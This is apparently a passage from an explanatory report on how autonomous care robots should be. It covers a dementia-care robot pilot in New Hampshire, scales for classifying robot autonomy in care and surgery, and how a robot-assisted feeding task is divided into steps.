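# Choosing how autonomous a care robot should be

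## What autonomy means in a care robot

A care robot helps people who need care, or their caregivers, in a home, a care home or a hospital. Some care robots lift or feed people. Others fetch things, give reminders, monitor safety or provide company. A robot's autonomy is how far it senses, decides and acts on a task without a person's input. Designers can set autonomy high or low for most of these jobs, and the setting affects how much work the robot saves, what happens when it makes a mistake, and how much say its user keeps.

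### A robot in a New Hampshire apartment

Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, live in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him and has struggled to find enough home care workers. Several times a day a wheeled robot rolls into their living room. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press account carried by the Los Angeles Times (2026), describes one visit. The robot asks aloud whether Brian wants to exercise, he says yes, and its screen changes from a cartoon face to a workout video that he follows. At other times it prompts him to eat lunch, drink water, take his medicine or begin his evening routine. It prompts him about washing only after he has gone into the bathroom.

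The couple's robot, which they call Robbie, is a Stretch 4, a slim machine on a wheeled base that the California company Hello Robot launched in May 2026 for just under $30,000. It makes its rounds without being sent, using its own cameras and sensors and others around the home to determine where it is and who is in the room. It then drives over and delivers the prompt. But people decided in advance what it may prompt about, and that list, the "care protocol", hangs on the couple's wall.

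Computer scientist Momotaz Begum's laboratory at the University of New Hampshire (UNH) runs the trial. Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, describes the wider project, in which the team works with five families for about six months each and adapts the software to every household. One man got a reminder to walk with his wife when the temperature passed 65 degrees Fahrenheit. Another household needed an alert because the husband, recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. Sajay Arthanat, the project's professor of occupational therapy, calls the robots "fully autonomous". In the same article, Begum calls the system a research prototype that graduate students maintain. Both descriptions can be true, because Arthanat is describing the robot's daily operation and Begum the months of engineering behind it. UNH (2026) has since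 reported that the system needs no daily maintenance, but gives no figures on failures or on how often the laboratory steps in.

Brenda is still her husband Brian's carer, and the only help the news report describes the robot giving at home is prompting. But she credits it with saving her hours of work a day, and she can now leave Brian with it while she buys groceries. This is the account of one couple, who sought out a robot when Brenda wrote to Begum about robotic dogs.

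Hello Robot defends the machine's simplicity. Its chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, told the Associated Press that a humanoid raises expectations that a robot has trouble meeting. In the company's launch statement, he also argued that a full-size humanoid can become dangerous when something fails, while Stretch is light and compact. Wessling (2026), in *Hello Robot's latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger*, adds that the company keeps the weight close to the floor and avoids motors that must work against gravity to raise the arm. These arguments come from the company selling the robot, and Edsinger conceded to Wessling that its safety layer is unfinished and uncertified. His co-founder, Charlie Kemp, expects to need another version before the company sells an assistive product. A light, stable body limits the damage that a bad decision can do, but it does not determine how many decisions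 the robot makes, and the Marquises' simple machine makes many.

### The main kinds of care robot

Feeding arms carry food to the mouth of someone who cannot feed themselves. The eater usually chooses each bite and when to take it, and the arm moves by itself. Lifting and transfer aids, which move a person between bed, wheelchair and bath, have little autonomy because a carer positions and controls them. Surgical robots also have little, since in most designs a surgeon at a console directs the instruments throughout. Hospital delivery robots have much more. Staff load them with linen, meals or medicines and choose a destination, and the robots find their own way there.

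Fetching robots have an arm on a mobile base. In people's homes they mostly follow a user's commands, while laboratories test versions that do more on their own. Telepresence robots carry a camera and a screen, and a distant relative or clinician drives them to look around and talk.

Socially assistive robots help by talking, prompting or keeping company rather than by physical work. *Designing Socially Assistive Robots for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia Patients* gives examples from Paro, a robotic baby seal, to Bandit, a humanlike torso that points, speaks and plays a simple game. An inappropriate remark does less immediate harm than a wrong arm movement, and most of these robots run by themselves once someone has switched them on. But *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for dementia, describes three studies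 of robots that helped with everyday tasks such as making tea while a human operator watched continuously and started the conversation.

*Applications of artificial intelligence in dementia research*, an earlier review, found that tests of social robots were short and had few participants. One robot, CompanionAble, spent two days in the homes of five couples. The New Hampshire pilots are far longer. UC Davis Health (2026) has announced a yearlong study of up to 25 residents who live alongside a companion robot named Abi, because researchers do not yet know what happens once the novelty fades.

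These names describe jobs, and one machine can do several of them. In Durham, Stretch 4 is used as a socially assistive robot. Georgena, a woman in Portland with multiple sclerosis, used it as a telepresence robot, with a tablet in place of its gripper, to tour an aquarium while her sisters were there in person. Other users use it to fetch drinks, close the blinds or feed themselves.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

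*Robotics in Social Care* (2017), a white paper from Britain's UK-RAS research network, defines autonomy as machines making their own decisions. According to the paper, this requires sensors such as cameras and microphones, planning software, and usually actuators (wheels, limbs and grippers) to carry out the plan. The definition is workable but too coarse, because it makes autonomy sound like something a robot either has or lacks.

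Bringing someone a glass of water involves sensing, deciding and acting. Sensing means finding out that the person has not drunk for hours, where the glass is and whether a chair blocks the way. Deciding covers whether and when to bring the water, as well as smaller matters such as the route and the grip. Acting means driving, grasping the glass and holding it out. Either the person or the robot can do each part.

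| Arrangement | Sensing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot prompts the person to drink | Robot, from a clock and room sensors | Robot, within a list that people wrote | Person fetches the water |
| Person drives the robot by phone | Person, by eye or through the cameras | Person | Robot, one command at a time |
| Person asks for water, robot fetches it | Robot | Person chooses the water; robot chooses route and grip | Robot |
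| Robot brings water unasked | Robot | Robot | Robot |

Brian Marquis, who can lift a glass but forgets to drink, has the arrangement in the first row. The second suits Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, does not speak, and tries out the Stretch robot for its maker. Evans knows when he is thirsty but cannot lift a glass. In each case the robot does the part of the task the man can no longer do and leaves him the rest, so neither would get his water if they swapped arrangements. Asking how autonomous a care robot should be is therefore of limited use until we know which part of the task its user can still do.

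A care robot's decisions can also be divided between the overall plan and its details. In *An Adaptive Software Framework for Dementia-care Robots*, Gu, Begum and colleagues (2020), working on an earlier robot at the same university, observed that existing systems followed a fixed plan, such as going to a certain place when a certain event occurred, and chose only details such as a safe path. Changing the plan took a robotics expert. Their system let the family change it by answering a questionnaire, mostly of yes/no and multiple-choice items, and used the answers to rewrite the robot's planning file. In the default protocol against wandering, the robot asks the person not to leave the house at night. If that fails, it plays a recorded video of the caregiver asking the same thing, and if that also fails, it telephones the caregiver and an emergency service. The family chooses the possible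 steps, and the robot uses its sensors to decide which to take next. Eight family caregivers redesigned the protocols on paper after watching graduate students act out the scenes. The study therefore tested whether families could tell the robot what they wanted, not whether the protocol would keep anyone safely indoors.

In a recent demonstration, the robot made many more of the decisions. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, connected a humanoid robot to GPT Astra, an OpenAI model that interprets images and text, and set it to work in a kitchen it had not seen before. In one task, a person asked it to fetch some forgotten medicine and throw out "the bad carton". The medicine was out of view, so the system searched its stored images and chose where to go and what to pick up. The robot therefore decided which object the person's words referred to. When someone has several prescriptions,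 that is the decision most worth checking.

### Capability, intelligence and personal autonomy

A robot's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is how much of that it does without a person's input. A surgical robot can be extremely precise and have almost no autonomy. A robot with little autonomy may even need extra hardware. In *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), a study with older adults at a care facility, researchers steered an earlier model of the Stretch robot with a gamepad and typed the sentences it spoke. They first had to add a louder speaker and three cameras, because the built-in camera did not show a remote operator enough.

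Intelligence is also separate from autonomy. A user can show Stretch 4 a prescription bottle and get help with the small print. That takes sophisticated image recognition but hardly any autonomy, since the user picks the bottle and decides what to do with the answer. A reminder triggered by a clock is more autonomous, because it starts without anyone's request, but it needs almost no intelligence.

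The most important distinction in care is between robot autonomy and personal autonomy, a person's ability to make and carry out their own decisions. One can increase while the other decreases. Before Stretch, Kemp's group at Georgia Tech worked with Evans on the PR2, a much larger research robot that Evans operated himself. According to IEEE Entrepreneurship, the PR2 gave him back some "bodily autonomy" and let him stay comfortable for hours without a caregiver constantly beside him. Control over the robot was part of the autonomy he gained.

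A more autonomous robot does not always reduce its user's autonomy. Brian Marquis said of the washing prompts that they "kind of set me free almost". Another man in the New Hampshire project first welcomed a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, then found it intrusive. Jing Wang, the project's nursing researcher, told Sanborn that the reminder had begun to affect his sense of independence because he already knew how to do this. Both men got automatic prompts about a daily routine. They probably reacted differently mainly because Marquis could not remember the step and the other man could.

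*Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that if help with medication stays the same while a person's abilities change, it undermines their autonomy and speeds up dependence. The paper draws on occupational therapy, where the rule is to match the help to what the person can do. Dementia changes what a person can do, so a prompt that insults someone this year may be necessary next year. Autonomy also depends on how the robot responds to a refusal. UNH's 2026 update describes the robot as ensuring that people comply with its prompts, which is a larger intrusion than a reminder they are free to ignore.

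### The basic trade-off

More autonomy can spare effort and staff time. It can also remove the person who would have caught an error.

The case for saving time is strong. A 2017 UK-RAS Network publication cited an estimate that nearly 1.2 million older people in Britain went without help they needed for daily living, though its first author was also a director of a company developing care robots. The New Hampshire team puts in-home help at nearly $6,000 a month. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 115 South Korean nursing-home workers, who rated moving and transferring people as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100. A robot that a worker has to operate may still reduce the physical strain on that worker. But to free the worker to help someone else, it has to run unsupervised for a while. An operator who watches a whole tea-making session saves very little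 labour.

Medicine is the clearest example of what is lost when the worker is absent. In the 2020 protocol, the robot reminds the person and calls the caregiver if there is no response, which covers a missed dose. The robot also used a motion sensor near the medicine, which can detect that someone came but not which tablet he swallowed. A wife in the kitchen might have noticed. In a companion survey of 104 South Koreans aged 65 and over, 29.8% had a related worry, that robots would mean fewer people coming to see them.

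Brenda Marquis turned to robots because she could not recruit enough help. For a family in that position, the alternative to a robot's imperfect reminder is no reminder. Limiting a robot's autonomy also has drawbacks, because someone must then steer it. That person may be a tired user or a remote operator who can see into the home, and either can make mistakes.

### Who makes the choice

Designers choose first, because they determine what the robot can do alone. Begum said in November 2025 that her team kept to prompts fitted to each family because general-purpose AI was not ready for robots that serve people directly. *HomeBody* has since run on such a model, but only in a kitchen demonstration without patients, so her caution about deployment still applies. Buyers, who may be families, care homes or public programmes, choose among what designers offer. South Korea's welfare ministry, for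 example, intends to extend its support step by step from smart-home pilots to physical care robots. Clinicians decide which exercises or medication routines a robot may lead. Regulators limit what a company may sell and for what purpose.

Users choose last, often from the options the others have left, and in dementia care the "user" may be two people with different interests. For example, a wife may want a reminder that her husband finds insulting. In the New Hampshire pilots, such a couple can discuss their disagreement with the researchers who write the software, and Wang describes shared decisions about whether to use the robot, how, and for what. Few buyers of a finished product will have that access. The team plans to follow the pilots with a larger randomised trial using standard protocols, which will leave each family less room to negotiate.

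## How robot autonomy is classified

Most of the scales available for describing a care robot's autonomy come from other fields: underwater machines, air traffic control, self-driving cars and surgery. Many rank how little a person takes part, while others split a task into functions and record who performs each one. Two careful people can therefore agree on everything a robot does and still assign it different levels of autonomy.

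### Ten levels for a single decision

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten levels of how much decision-making an operator could pass to a computer. They were studying seabed machines that people operate from the surface. This is teleoperation, a person's direct control of a robot's movements from nearby or far away. Later authors reworded the list, and most people now quote the reworded version.

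The scale's ten levels can be illustrated with one decision, such as whether a robot should bring an older woman a drink. At level 1, she decides and acts without the computer's help. At level 2, the computer offers her every option, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if she approves. At level 6, it gives her a limited time to object before going ahead. From level 7 upwards, it acts without waiting for her. At level 7 it always tells her afterwards, at level 8 only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores her.

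The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal in care because the robot no longer waits for approval and instead acts unless the person objects in time. Someone who speaks slowly after a stroke can refuse at level 5 by not answering, but at level 6 the robot may act before she can object, even though it asks the same question in the same words.

Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports. That can still matter to a son who lives in another city and wants to know whether his mother has been drinking fluids. The scale covers the choice of an action and the report on it, but not how the robot detected that she might be thirsty or whether it can carry a full glass without spilling it.

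### A level for each function

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function has its own level of automation, from low to high, so a machine is described by four levels.

A bed alert like the one a New Hampshire family needed shows why this helps. The sensor picks up the husband's movement and the software interprets it as an attempt to get up, without his wife's involvement. She then decides whether to go to him and provides any help herself. With a powered hoist, the carer looks, judges and decides, and the motor lifts. A single scale might place the alert and the hoist near the middle, even though their four-part profiles have almost nothing in common.

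Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a way to choose the levels. Designers should first consider the effect on the person working with the machine: her workload, whether she still knows what is happening, whether she will stop checking the machine, and whether she will lose the skill to do the job herself. They should then consider how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. For air traffic control, the researchers accepted a high level of automation in gathering and analysing information, if it was reliable, but wanted a lower level for decisions in which a mistake would be dangerous. By the same reasoning, a care home could use software to watch for falls in every room but leave staff to judge whether it is safe to lift someone who has fallen.

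### Ten levels for service robots

*Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers (2014), covers robots that share a space with the people they serve. Its scale also has ten levels, based on who does the sensing, planning and acting. The care examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting | Care example |
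|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Person | Person | Person | A carer feeds a resident with a spoon |
| 2. Teleoperation | Both | Person | Both | A daughter drives a telepresence robot around her father's flat |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | Both | Person | Both | She drives it, but it brakes when she steers it towards a chair |
| 4. Batch processing | Both | Person | Robot | A nurse sets a delivery robot's stops in order, and it makes the round |
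| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Robot | The robot proposes two exercise plans, a therapist picks one, and the robot leads it |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot goes for a user's slippers, and he redirects it when it enters the wrong room |
| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot cannot find the slippers and asks him where to look |
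| 8. Executive control | Robot | Both | Robot | A user asks for water, and the robot works out how to get it |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot | The robot runs the afternoon's reminders while a carer watches and can stop it |
| 10. Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | The robot detects that someone has not drunk for hours and brings water |

In shared control (levels 6 and 7), the person and the robot both shape the same action. Levels 5, 6 and 7 have identical entries in the three middle columns but differ in who steps in and when. In the slippers example, a user at level 6 has to notice the mistake himself, which he can do only if he is watching. At level 7 he can look away, but then he depends on the robot to detect that it is stuck. For someone whose attention wanders, this difference probably matters more than anything in the columns.

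Beer, Fisk and Rogers also set out a procedure for choosing a level of autonomy. The designer first considers what the robot is to do, how serious a failure would be, who would be responsible for it, and how unpredictable the surroundings are. The designer then decides which parts of the task the robot should take on, and how much of each. Those answers place the robot on the scale. Finally, the designer checks how that level is likely to affect the user's trust, workload, acceptance of the robot and awareness of what it is doing, and returns to the earlier steps if the effects look bad. Under this procedure, carrying laundry and carrying medicines can call for different levels, even for the same robot in the same corridor.

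Few researchers seem to have worked this way. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) describes an earlier review that compared the autonomy levels researchers chose for their social robots with published guidance on choosing one. The levels did not match the guidance, and researchers rarely explained their choice.

### The medical scales

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, has a technical report on medical devices with some autonomy, IEC/TR 60601-4-1. According to the summary in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022), the 2017 edition describes a device's degree of autonomy through four functions that someone or something has to perform: generating an option (a possible course of action), selecting an option, executing it and monitoring it.

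Monitoring, the fourth function in the IEC report, is the useful addition. For example, a hospital bed might turn patients to prevent pressure sores. The software proposes a turn (generate), a nurse approves it (select), and the bed moves (execute). Somebody must then make sure that the patient's arm is not trapped (monitor). Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, object that the report deals only with technical measures and neglects the interaction between people and robots on which safety depends.

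Surgeons more often use a scale from 0 to 5, which Nagy and Haidegger trace to the levels for self-driving cars. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues set out a widely used version in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2017. At level 0 the robot only follows the user's commands. At level 1 it gives some mechanical guidance while the surgeon keeps continuous control, and at level 2 it performs a specific task, such as a row of stitches, once the surgeon starts it. At level 3 it proposes strategies, and the surgeon chooses or approves one. A level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a level 5 robot needs no doctor.

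The scales also differ in their level names and starting points. Nagy and Haidegger call level 3 "supervised autonomy", while Lee and colleagues call it "conditional autonomy". Yang's group put purely teleoperated robots at level 0. Lee and colleagues start at level 1, which includes every robot under continuous surgeon control.

Nagy and Haidegger thought that the level of autonomy alone was not enough to judge a surgical robot by, because most research on automated surgery is done on plastic models. They added a five-step scale for the surroundings, from a training board to living, moving tissue, and another for the task, from moving pegs to stopping acute bleeding. Care robots need similar scales. The humanoid in the *HomeBody* demonstration found medicine by itself in an unfamiliar kitchen. A robot that did the same in a cluttered bedroom, with a confused person walking about, would have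 the same level of autonomy but would have passed a much harder test.

### Forms of autonomy that a level leaves out

All these scales treat autonomy mainly as a lack of human involvement. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 research papers on human-robot interaction that used the word "autonomy" or a related word. Of these, 238 used it only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", and 235 stated or implied a definition. Of those 235 definitions, 178 also concerned how little a human operator took part.

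Kim and colleagues call this *operational autonomy* and distinguish it from five other forms. *Intentional autonomy* is the degree to which the robot pursues a goal it represents internally. A robot that moves at random around a care-home lounge has full operational autonomy because nobody steers it, but no intentional autonomy because it is not pursuing a goal. *Shared autonomy* is the degree to which operator and robot are both purposefully involved. *Non-deterministic autonomy* is how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified in advance.

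The last two forms concern what the robot does while running. *Cognitive autonomy* covers reasoning and decisions, including moral ones, and *physical autonomy* covers movement and energy, such as whether the robot can leave an enclosure or recharge itself. One experiment in the review used a robot that was passive as a walking aid but could drive to the user by itself in autonomous mode.

In these terms, the New Hampshire robots that Arthanat called "fully autonomous" have high operational autonomy but much lower non-deterministic autonomy, because people write the robots' list of prompts.

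Kim and colleagues also reject the assumption that a person must do less when a robot does more. When an operator directs a swarm of drones, both the operator and the drones do a lot of work. The same could be true when a therapist adjusts an exercise session while a robot corrects the patient's posture.

This affects how to interpret experiments. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted a robot more when it had more autonomy, and another in which they trusted it less. They suggest that one study measured how often a human intervened, while the other measured the robot's mental abilities. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Parts of the taxonomy also have little support. Only three papers used an intentional definition and four used a physical one, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure non-deterministic autonomy.

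### One feeding arm under three schemes

A feeding arm might help a woman who cannot use her hands. A carer cuts up the food, fills three bowls and sits nearby. The arm's camera finds the bowls, and a screen shows them to her. She chooses carrots by pressing a switch beside her head. Software selects a piece and a fork angle, and the arm lifts the piece and stops a short distance from her mouth. When the camera detects that her mouth is open, the arm moves the fork in, then withdraws it after she bites. If the arm drops two pieces in a row, it prompts her for instructions.

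Beer, Fisk and Rogers's scale classifies the feeding arm by who senses, plans and acts. The robot senses the food and the woman's mouth, and it carries out the movements. She and the robot share the planning, since she chooses the food and the moment while the software chooses the piece and the path. This combination is level 8, executive control. The arm moves to level 7 when it asks for help after dropping food. A buyer who reads "level 8 out of 10" could easily conclude that the woman has little say in her meal, although she decides what she eats and when.

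Classifying the arm by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions gives a fuller result. Acquiring information, analysing it and carrying out the action are all highly automated. Selecting decisions has no single level, because the arm makes or shares several. Choosing the food is at level 2 of the ten, since the arm shows the user all the bowls and she picks. Choosing the piece of carrot is at level 7 or above, because the software chooses and the arm acts. Putting the fork in her mouth is designed for level 5, with her open mouth as approval.

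That last level is less certain than it looks, because people also open their mouths to talk, cough or yawn. If the camera cannot tell the difference, the arm will sometimes act on an approval she never gave. Requiring a separate "yes" from the switch would restore level 5 in practice, but she would have to press it one more time for every bite.

Dividing the task into the IEC report's functions makes it easier to see what the robot doesn't do. The software generates the options, she selects the food, and the software selects the piece. The arm executes the movement and monitors the fork, but it cannot monitor whether she has swallowed or is choking, so the carer in the next chair does. If a home bought the arm to free the carer for other residents, it would be removing the only person who monitors this, and its manager could not have known that from "level 8" alone.

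### Counting surgical robots

Surgery is the only branch of medicine where researchers have applied an autonomy scale to a whole national market. Lee and colleagues searched the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and December 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots.

Forty-two of the 49 robots (86%) were at Level 1, under the surgeon's continuous control. Four (8%) were at Level 2 and could carry out preprogrammed actions for a particular task. Three (6%) were at Level 3 and could generate a plan for the individual patient. None were at Level 4 or 5.

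The three Level 3 systems do different work. TSolution One plans and carries out bone milling for hip and knee operations while the surgeon watches the cutting tool. iSR'obot Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples from the prostate and positions the needle guide. ARTAS iX selects and harvests hair follicles for transplants. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Lee and colleagues argue that this description is now questionable because some systems automate planning and execution.

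The FDA treated all 49 robots as moderate-risk devices. Makers brought 44 of them (90%) to market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five used the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the risk of a device that has no such predecessor. All three Level 3 robots came through 510(k). Lee and colleagues worry about "predicate creep", in which each new robot resembles the one before it, but the small changes add up to a machine far more complex than the original.

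Only 19 of the 49 robots (39%) had clinical data: all three at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2, and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The more autonomous robots had it more often, but the difference may mean little because only seven robots were above Level 1. FDA documents mentioned machine learning for two robots, and companies advertised it for three more. Neither the FDA documents nor the advertising mentioned it for TSolution One, which is at Level 3, so a robot can reach that level without it.

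Lee and colleagues warn that a robot's level of autonomy is not a complete guide to its risk, because risk also depends on the procedure. In their results, the hair-transplant robot is at Level 3 and every neurosurgery robot they found is at Level 1, even though a mistake in the brain is far worse than damaging a hair follicle. Similarly, in a care home, a robot that chooses songs by itself has more autonomy than a hoist that a carer controls throughout, but the hoist is riskier because it can drop someone.

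### Why one bone-milling robot gets two numbers

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, use a six-level surgical scale and classify the work of bone-milling robots as a Level 4 action. Lee and colleagues, however, put one such robot, TSolution One, at Level 3.

Both groups describe the operation in much the same way. Software or the surgeon prepares a plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot removes the bone under supervision. Lee and colleagues classify this as Level 3, which they define as the system generating a strategy for the patient and the surgeon reviewing it. Gumbs and colleagues look at whether the surgeon or the robot alters the tissue, and they classify the operation as Level 4 because the robot cuts the bone.

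AquaBeam, another robot in Lee and colleagues' list, shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. It removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled waterjet after the treatment map is complete. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2, but if the test is whether a machine alters the tissue under supervision, AquaBeam qualifies for Level 4 as much as any bone mill does.

Lee and colleagues' placement fits the older definitions better, because Yang's group reserved level 4 for robots that make medical decisions, and a robot that follows an approved cutting plan makes none. Gumbs and colleagues note that this kind of autonomy may be programmed rather than learned. But they make a good argument with the cardiac pacemaker, which senses, decides and acts for years without a clinician and which they place at level 5 "in all but name". Doctors and patients long ago accepted full autonomy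 in devices with one narrow job. Gumbs and colleagues want every surgical technology to have a declared and validated level, which can work only if the people declaring the levels agree on what the levels measure.

### When a scripted robot counts as fully autonomous

The term "fully autonomous" is problematic for socially assistive robots. Maure and Bruno reviewed 70 studies from January 2019 to July 2023, 44.3% of them in health and the rest in education and workplaces. They classified 68.6% of the robots as fully autonomous, 17.1% as semi-autonomous and 14.3% as non-autonomous.

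To get these figures, they recorded whether a human or the robot system handled each of a robot's senses (vision, hearing, touch and others) and means of action (movement, speech, facial expression, lights and display). They counted a robot as fully autonomous if it handled every sense and means of action it used, even if a person set the goal and the robot had no artificial intelligence. One robot spoke from a script regardless of what the user did. Such a robot is fully autonomous under these rules but has almost no non-deterministic autonomy in Kim and colleagues' taxonomy.

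The 68.6% figure also doesn't represent social robots in general. Maure and Bruno's search required papers to mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, which, as they point out, favours robots with some autonomy. They also left out designs whose level of autonomy can change during use. If either a human or the robot could handle a sense, they credited it to the robot.

The figures for each sense are more informative than the total. Robots handled vision in 48.6% of the studies and humans in 24.3%. Robots handled hearing in 28.6% and humans in 17.1%, and some research teams avoided hearing because speech recognition was too inaccurate. Touch was always automatic, mostly through tablets and buttons. In one study with older people, a caregiver talked to them through the robot much as she would at work.

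These figures are already out of date for speech. None of the 70 studies let a robot hold an open-ended conversation by itself, and Maure and Bruno think research with large language models came too late for their search. The studies are also of little use for understanding long-term care, because only 11.4% included people aged 65 or over and 68.6% consisted of a single session.

### Reporting four dimensions instead of one

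Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward Autonomous Clinics* that anyone reporting on a clinical robot should describe four linked dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what its AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable.

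A robot for stroke exercises would need four entries, one for each dimension. It might guide the patient's arm by itself, recommend a harder exercise, and run a 20-minute session without anyone touching the controls, while a therapist sets the plan and is responsible for the result. Only the last dimension covers responsibility, which most of the older scales do not specify.

Wu and colleagues sort systems into four levels and suggest what to test at each. At *low* autonomy a person has continuous control, and testers should look at delays and mechanical safety. At *assistant* autonomy a person approves recommendations or movements, so the false alarm rate matters. At *task-based* autonomy the robot does a bounded job under supervision, and testers should count how often people intervene and how often the robot makes a safety stop. *High* autonomy covers work in several steps with rare intervention,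 so it needs an audit trail and checks on whether the system asks for help at the right times. Wu and colleagues set no fixed pass marks, because the acceptable delay or force varies with the task.

Their examples class long-term monitoring by a companion robot as high autonomy and a robot that sews tissue as task-based autonomy. This makes sense if "high" means working for a long time without anyone stepping in. A buyer who took it to mean "most dangerous" would be misled.

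The autonomy level assigned to a robot can depend heavily on the classification scheme. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a pilot trial with 229 surgical patients, a social robot on the ward gave education, support and basic triage. They class it as assistant autonomy because staff wrote its scripts, supervised any escalation and kept responsibility for care. Maure and Bruno's rules would class it as fully autonomous if it delivered those scripts without an operator.

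The four dimensions are more useful than the four levels, because a report that gives only "task-based" omits most of the detail that Wu and colleagues wanted to keep. Their scheme also treats human intervention as lowering autonomy, a trade-off that Kim and colleagues reject. The scheme comes from a narrative review, so for now it is a suggestion about good reporting.

### Which scheme suits which decision

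At the start of a project, designers can use Beer, Fisk and Rogers's procedure to divide up the task, then set a level of automation for each of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's functions. This stops them from automating a decision merely because they have automated the sensing that comes before it.

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale is still one of the best guides to wording and timing a robot's prompts. A team choosing between levels 5 and 6 must decide whether an unanswered question counts as consent. Choosing between levels 7, 8 and 9 means deciding what the family will be told after the robot acts.

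A care home planning its staffing should use the IEC report's functions and assign a named person to the "monitor" function for every hour the robot runs. Clinicians who approve a robot for exercises or medication routines need Wu and colleagues' fourth dimension, because it identifies who can overrule the robot and who is accountable.

A robot's level of autonomy is not enough to judge how dangerous it is. Anyone assessing danger should also describe the procedure, as Lee and colleagues advise, and the surroundings and the difficulty of the task, as Nagy and Haidegger do. Researchers comparing studies should record whether a person or the robot handled each part of sensing and acting, and say which of Kim and colleagues' forms of autonomy they mean.

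A single number for autonomy is enough for rough sorting, such as identifying which robots do any planning of their own. A family choosing a robot will learn more by asking its maker what the robot does when nobody responds to it, and who is told about it.

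## Dividing a care task into steps: robot-assisted feeding

Feeding shows how designers can divide a task and choose a level of autonomy for each part. Each bite repeats the same few steps, and researchers have tested different divisions of the work with people who need help to eat.

Feeding machines date from the 1970s, when users of the Morewood Spoon Lifter pushed food into a pedal-controlled spoon with a rod worn on the head. Companies later sold robotic versions, but according to *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), which presents a new utensil for feeding robots, only the Neater Eater and the Obi are still on sale, and few people use them. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues suspect that the others failed because their fixed movements missed food, dropped it or made people strain their necks to reach it. Research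 robots use cameras and force sensors to adapt each movement to the food and the eater, so they have more to decide.

### The steps in a single bite

A bite involves at least five decisions, and either the robot or the person can make each of them.

| Step | What the robot must perceive | What a wrong decision does | What the person does if the choice is theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the food | Which shapes on the plate are separate pieces | Brings something the person does not want | Points to a piece |
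| Pick it up | The position, height and shape of the piece | Leaves the fork empty or pushes the food away | Chooses the fork's angle, or steers it |
| Time the approach | Whether the person is ready to eat | Interrupts a conversation, or brings food during a cough | Gives a signal |
| Bring it to the mouth | Where the face and mouth are, and what is in the way | Stops out of reach, or sends a fork towards the eyes | Starts the movement, or steers it |
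| Recover from a miss | That the fork is empty or a movement has failed | Offers an empty fork, or repeats the same mistake | Notices, then retries, goes back or takes over |

Nanavati and colleagues built their robot, an arm with a fork and a wrist camera, at the University of Washington. The person taps a piece of food in a live picture of the plate, image software outlines three possible pieces around that point, and the person picks one. The robot computes how to skewer it, lifts it and waits. When the person taps again, the robot locates their face with the camera and moves the fork in a straight line to the mouth. It stops if it meets a force of more than one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. Another tap moves the arm away. The person can also switch on "auto-continue", so that the robot proceeds without some of these taps. On Beer, Fisk and Rogers's scale, the choice of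 food is decision support and the arm's movements are supervisory control.

If the robot fails to pick up food, the person loses a minute, but a fork near the eyes could injure them. A single level of autonomy for the whole bite would have to be low enough for the approach to the face, so the person would have to supervise the skewering of each piece of food just as closely.

The effort of deciding also depends on how the person operates the controls. In the team's campus trial, a man who used his phone by voice took a median of 22 seconds to mark the piece he wanted, because pointing to a spot in a picture by voice is slow. Another man took 10 seconds with a joystick held in his mouth, and people who could touch the screen took about 6 seconds. The man using voice control also had to finish chewing and wait for a pause in the conversation before he could send the fork away.

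### The 2020 laboratory comparison

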